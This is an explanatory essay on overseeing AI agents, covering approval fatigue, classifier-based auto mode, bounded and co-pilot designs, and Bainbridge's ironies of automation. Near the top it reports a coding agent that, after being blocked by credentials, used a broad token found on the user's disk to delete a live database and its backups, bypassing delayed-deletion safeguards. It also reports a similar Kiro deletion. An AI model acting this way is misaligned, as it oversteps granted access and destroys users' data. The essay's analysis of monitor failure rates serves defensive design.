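In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which provides software to car-rental businesses. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when mismatched credentials blocked it. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, but that volume held the live database.

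In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of how the command got through. The agent found a token, a stored digital key, on the user's computer and used it to send the deletion command directly to Railway's programming interface. The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but its set-up process did not make that option obvious. Deletions made on Railway's website took effect only after 48 hours and users could undo them, but the programming interface deleted the volume immediately.

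The backups seemed to be gone too. PocketOS had a three-month-old copy, and its founder, Jer Crane, spent hours helping customers reconstruct bookings made since then from payment records and e-mails. Railway eventually recovered the data. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage at 30 hours.

The agent's written instructions included one never to guess. Afterwards it listed the rules it had broken, which shows that it had access to them but is weak evidence of why it acted as it did. A range check would not have prevented the deletion either, because deleting a volume is a legitimate request, but an access token limited to the test environment would have.

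Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to backups and to deletions made through the programming interface, which gives the delete command the safe state it lacked. Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's tool server, which offers agents a fixed list of actions and leaves no token on the user's disk. But Railway already had many protections in its point-and-click products, and the agent bypassed them with the old token. The tool server will therefore protect a system only if someone also closes unsafe routes like that one.

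Crane blamed Railway's design more than the agent. In another case, according to reports collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*, Amazon's coding tool Kiro deleted part of a working system in December 2025, which interrupted a customer cost-tracking service for about 13 hours. Amazon blames a misconfigured access role and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. If so, that is a reason to fix the role, whether the tool or a person made the mistake.

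### What people catch when they approve

Many coding agents ask a person before they run a command. Claude Code users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's first article on auto mode, and 97% according to the August 2026 one. Most requests are probably harmless, so these figures don't prove that users are careless. How often people stop the dangerous ones matters more.

To measure how often people reject dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and told them they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous could run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. They caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

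Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a separate language model reviews the agent's commands and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so the two together would have caught 943, or 89.6%.

These results favour a product that Anthropic sells. The testers were not working on their own code, so a careless approval had no consequences for them. An accelerator operator who knows the machine would probably do better. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, auto mode missed 17%, usually because it identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

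The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections must have been matters of taste, but the gap suggests that people think harder about a plan than about a single request. This supports dividing the work as in Toronto, where a researcher approved the campaign and software checked each injection.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described the underlying problem in industrial plants where a computer ran the process and a person had to notice faults and take over. Bainbridge reports that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for more than about half an hour when little happens on the display. Making them write down the readings doesn't help, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

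Taking over from automation is also difficult. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over suddenly has no such preparation and may be out of practice. Something has probably gone wrong by then, so the job calls for more skill than usual. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control.

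Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown for processes that are simple and cheap to stop. She says a process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process. A research agent is usually simple and cheap to stop. It can pause overnight and wait for someone to read its records, as the A-Lab's robots wait for help when a rack jams.

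Asking for approval more often can make oversight less effective. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion with a model of a reviewer who tires. A simplified calculation with Anthropic's figures shows how. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests, including four dangerous ones spread evenly through the session, and a reviewer catches 17% of the dangerous requests among the first 50 and 5% after that. A reviewer who sees all 200 catches an average of 0.32 dangerous requests. If software forwards only the 20 riskiest requests, and these include three of the four dangerous ones, the average rises to 0.51. Most of the dangerous requests still get through, so approval can't be the only protection.

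*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the overload "oversight saturation" and notes that it can begin long before any failure reveals it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends measuring how well oversight works. A facility could do this as Anthropic did, by occasionally inserting a harmless fake request and recording whether the operator rejects it. The fakes should be rare and clearly separate from the agent's real record, because Bainbridge warns that operators will stop trusting a system if someone artificially adds to its failures.

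### How much autonomy to design for

If people are poor monitors, one response is to build machines that need less monitoring. *Toward a Fully Autonomous, AI-Native Particle Accelerator* (Tennant, 2026) argues that AI should be the primary operator of future accelerators, which may have millions of sensor channels, more than a control-room team could follow. Engineers designed today's accelerators around human operators, so an AI system added later may lack the sensors and spare parts it needs to recover from a fault. Under Tennant's proposal, designers would ask whether the AI could fix or work around a failure in each subsystem at 3 a.m. AI would help design the accelerator, its diagnostics and its experiments together, with interchangeable modules and robots for repairs.

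The proposal keeps the interlocks. If an AI component crashes or its output is uncertain, control returns to conventional software or the machine goes into standby. People set the goals and make the safety-critical choices. Tennant expects fully autonomous operation to be more than ten years away.

Bainbridge's findings strengthen the case for machines that can recover by themselves, since they don't depend on a bored supervisor to intervene. But the idea suits a computer cluster better than an accelerator because, as Tennant concedes, nobody can swap a superconducting magnet the way a data centre swaps a power supply.

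But the hardest decisions still go to people. In one of Tennant's examples, the AI finds an anomaly in the cooling system and asks the supervisor to choose between cutting the beam power by 20% and attempting a controlled shutdown of the affected module. A supervisor who has not run the machine for months would have to make that choice with little sense of its condition. An AI system that helps decide where to place sensors might also leave out those that would expose its mistakes. Tennant proposes training a new profession of AI supervisors, but leaves open what would count as adequate testing for an AI system that controls a billion-dollar facility.

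Du and colleagues propose keeping agents within fixed bounds. Their best argument is that the bounds hold however the model behaves, so nobody has to predict how reliable the next model will be. In their design, the agent interprets the task and proposes actions, while separate services check permissions, carry out the commands and record the results. Handing a task to another agent never adds permissions. An agent's report that it has finished does not count as proof, so if the agent restarts a failed service, for example, a new measurement has to show that the service works again.

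Bounded agents can still be useful. One at the Advanced Photon Source searched for the cause of an unwanted 60-hertz motion of the beam and found a magnet power supply that stood out from the others. Staff plan to inspect it.

One objection is that bounds cover only the dangers people foresaw, and a bounded agent can still report a false result. Du and colleagues respond to this only by having experts review the analysis. Another objection is that waiting for approval causes delay. If the agent in the overnight example needs approval at 3 a.m., it loses six of its 15 hours. Du and colleagues address this by reserving human confirmation for consequential or irreversible actions. Reviewers also tire less because they get fewer requests, but someone has to list those actions correctly.

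The laboratories' staff currently favour close human control. *Agentic AI for User Facilities* (Hellert, Abramov and colleagues, 2026) reports on a January 2026 workshop in Berkeley with 100 participants from eight Department of Energy facilities and two allied ones. The participants agreed on a "co-pilot" model, in which agents have read-only access by default, recommend actions, and need a person's approval for consequential steps. An agent would receive part of its user's permissions instead of special privileges, and on a beamline those permissions would last only as long as the user's beam time. Tennant is a co-author, so the two positions are closer than they sound, differing mainly on whether human approval is a stage towards autonomy or a lasting requirement.

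The best argument for the co-pilot is that facilities can benefit from it now, while they collect evidence about whether agents should have more authority. The workshop report warns that trust can collapse after one prominent failure, and a read-only agent is much less likely to cause one.

Bainbridge would reply that co-pilots also erode the manual skills of the people who supervise them. The participants called this loss of skill the most critical structural risk they had identified, and they want facilities to treat manual competence as an operational requirement, with training and regular drills. But drills take up machine time, so a facility that adopted agents to gain machine time will have an incentive to cut them.

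The report also predicts that facilities will adopt agents only if they bring roughly tenfold improvements, which are hard to achieve when a person must approve the agent's plan. A task that takes an hour would have to take six minutes. If an operator needs ten minutes to review the plan, the task can be at most six times faster, even if the agent's work takes no time. In one of the report's examples of such a gain, a Bayesian optimizer aligned a mirror in about ten minutes instead of a day. People can leave this kind of optimizer to search within limits they set beforehand.

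Developers of coding agents have already moved away from having users approve each step. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans. After three blocked commands in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval, or ends the process if no user is present. This resembles the safety filter on Duke's ion trap, except that a language model decides what to block. The workshop participants want facilities to demonstrate that their AI systems are separate from the hardware that protects the machine. A research agent on a cluster has no such hardware, so the scheduler's quotas and the storage service's permissions have to provide that protection, and they work only if someone sets them narrowly before the agent starts.
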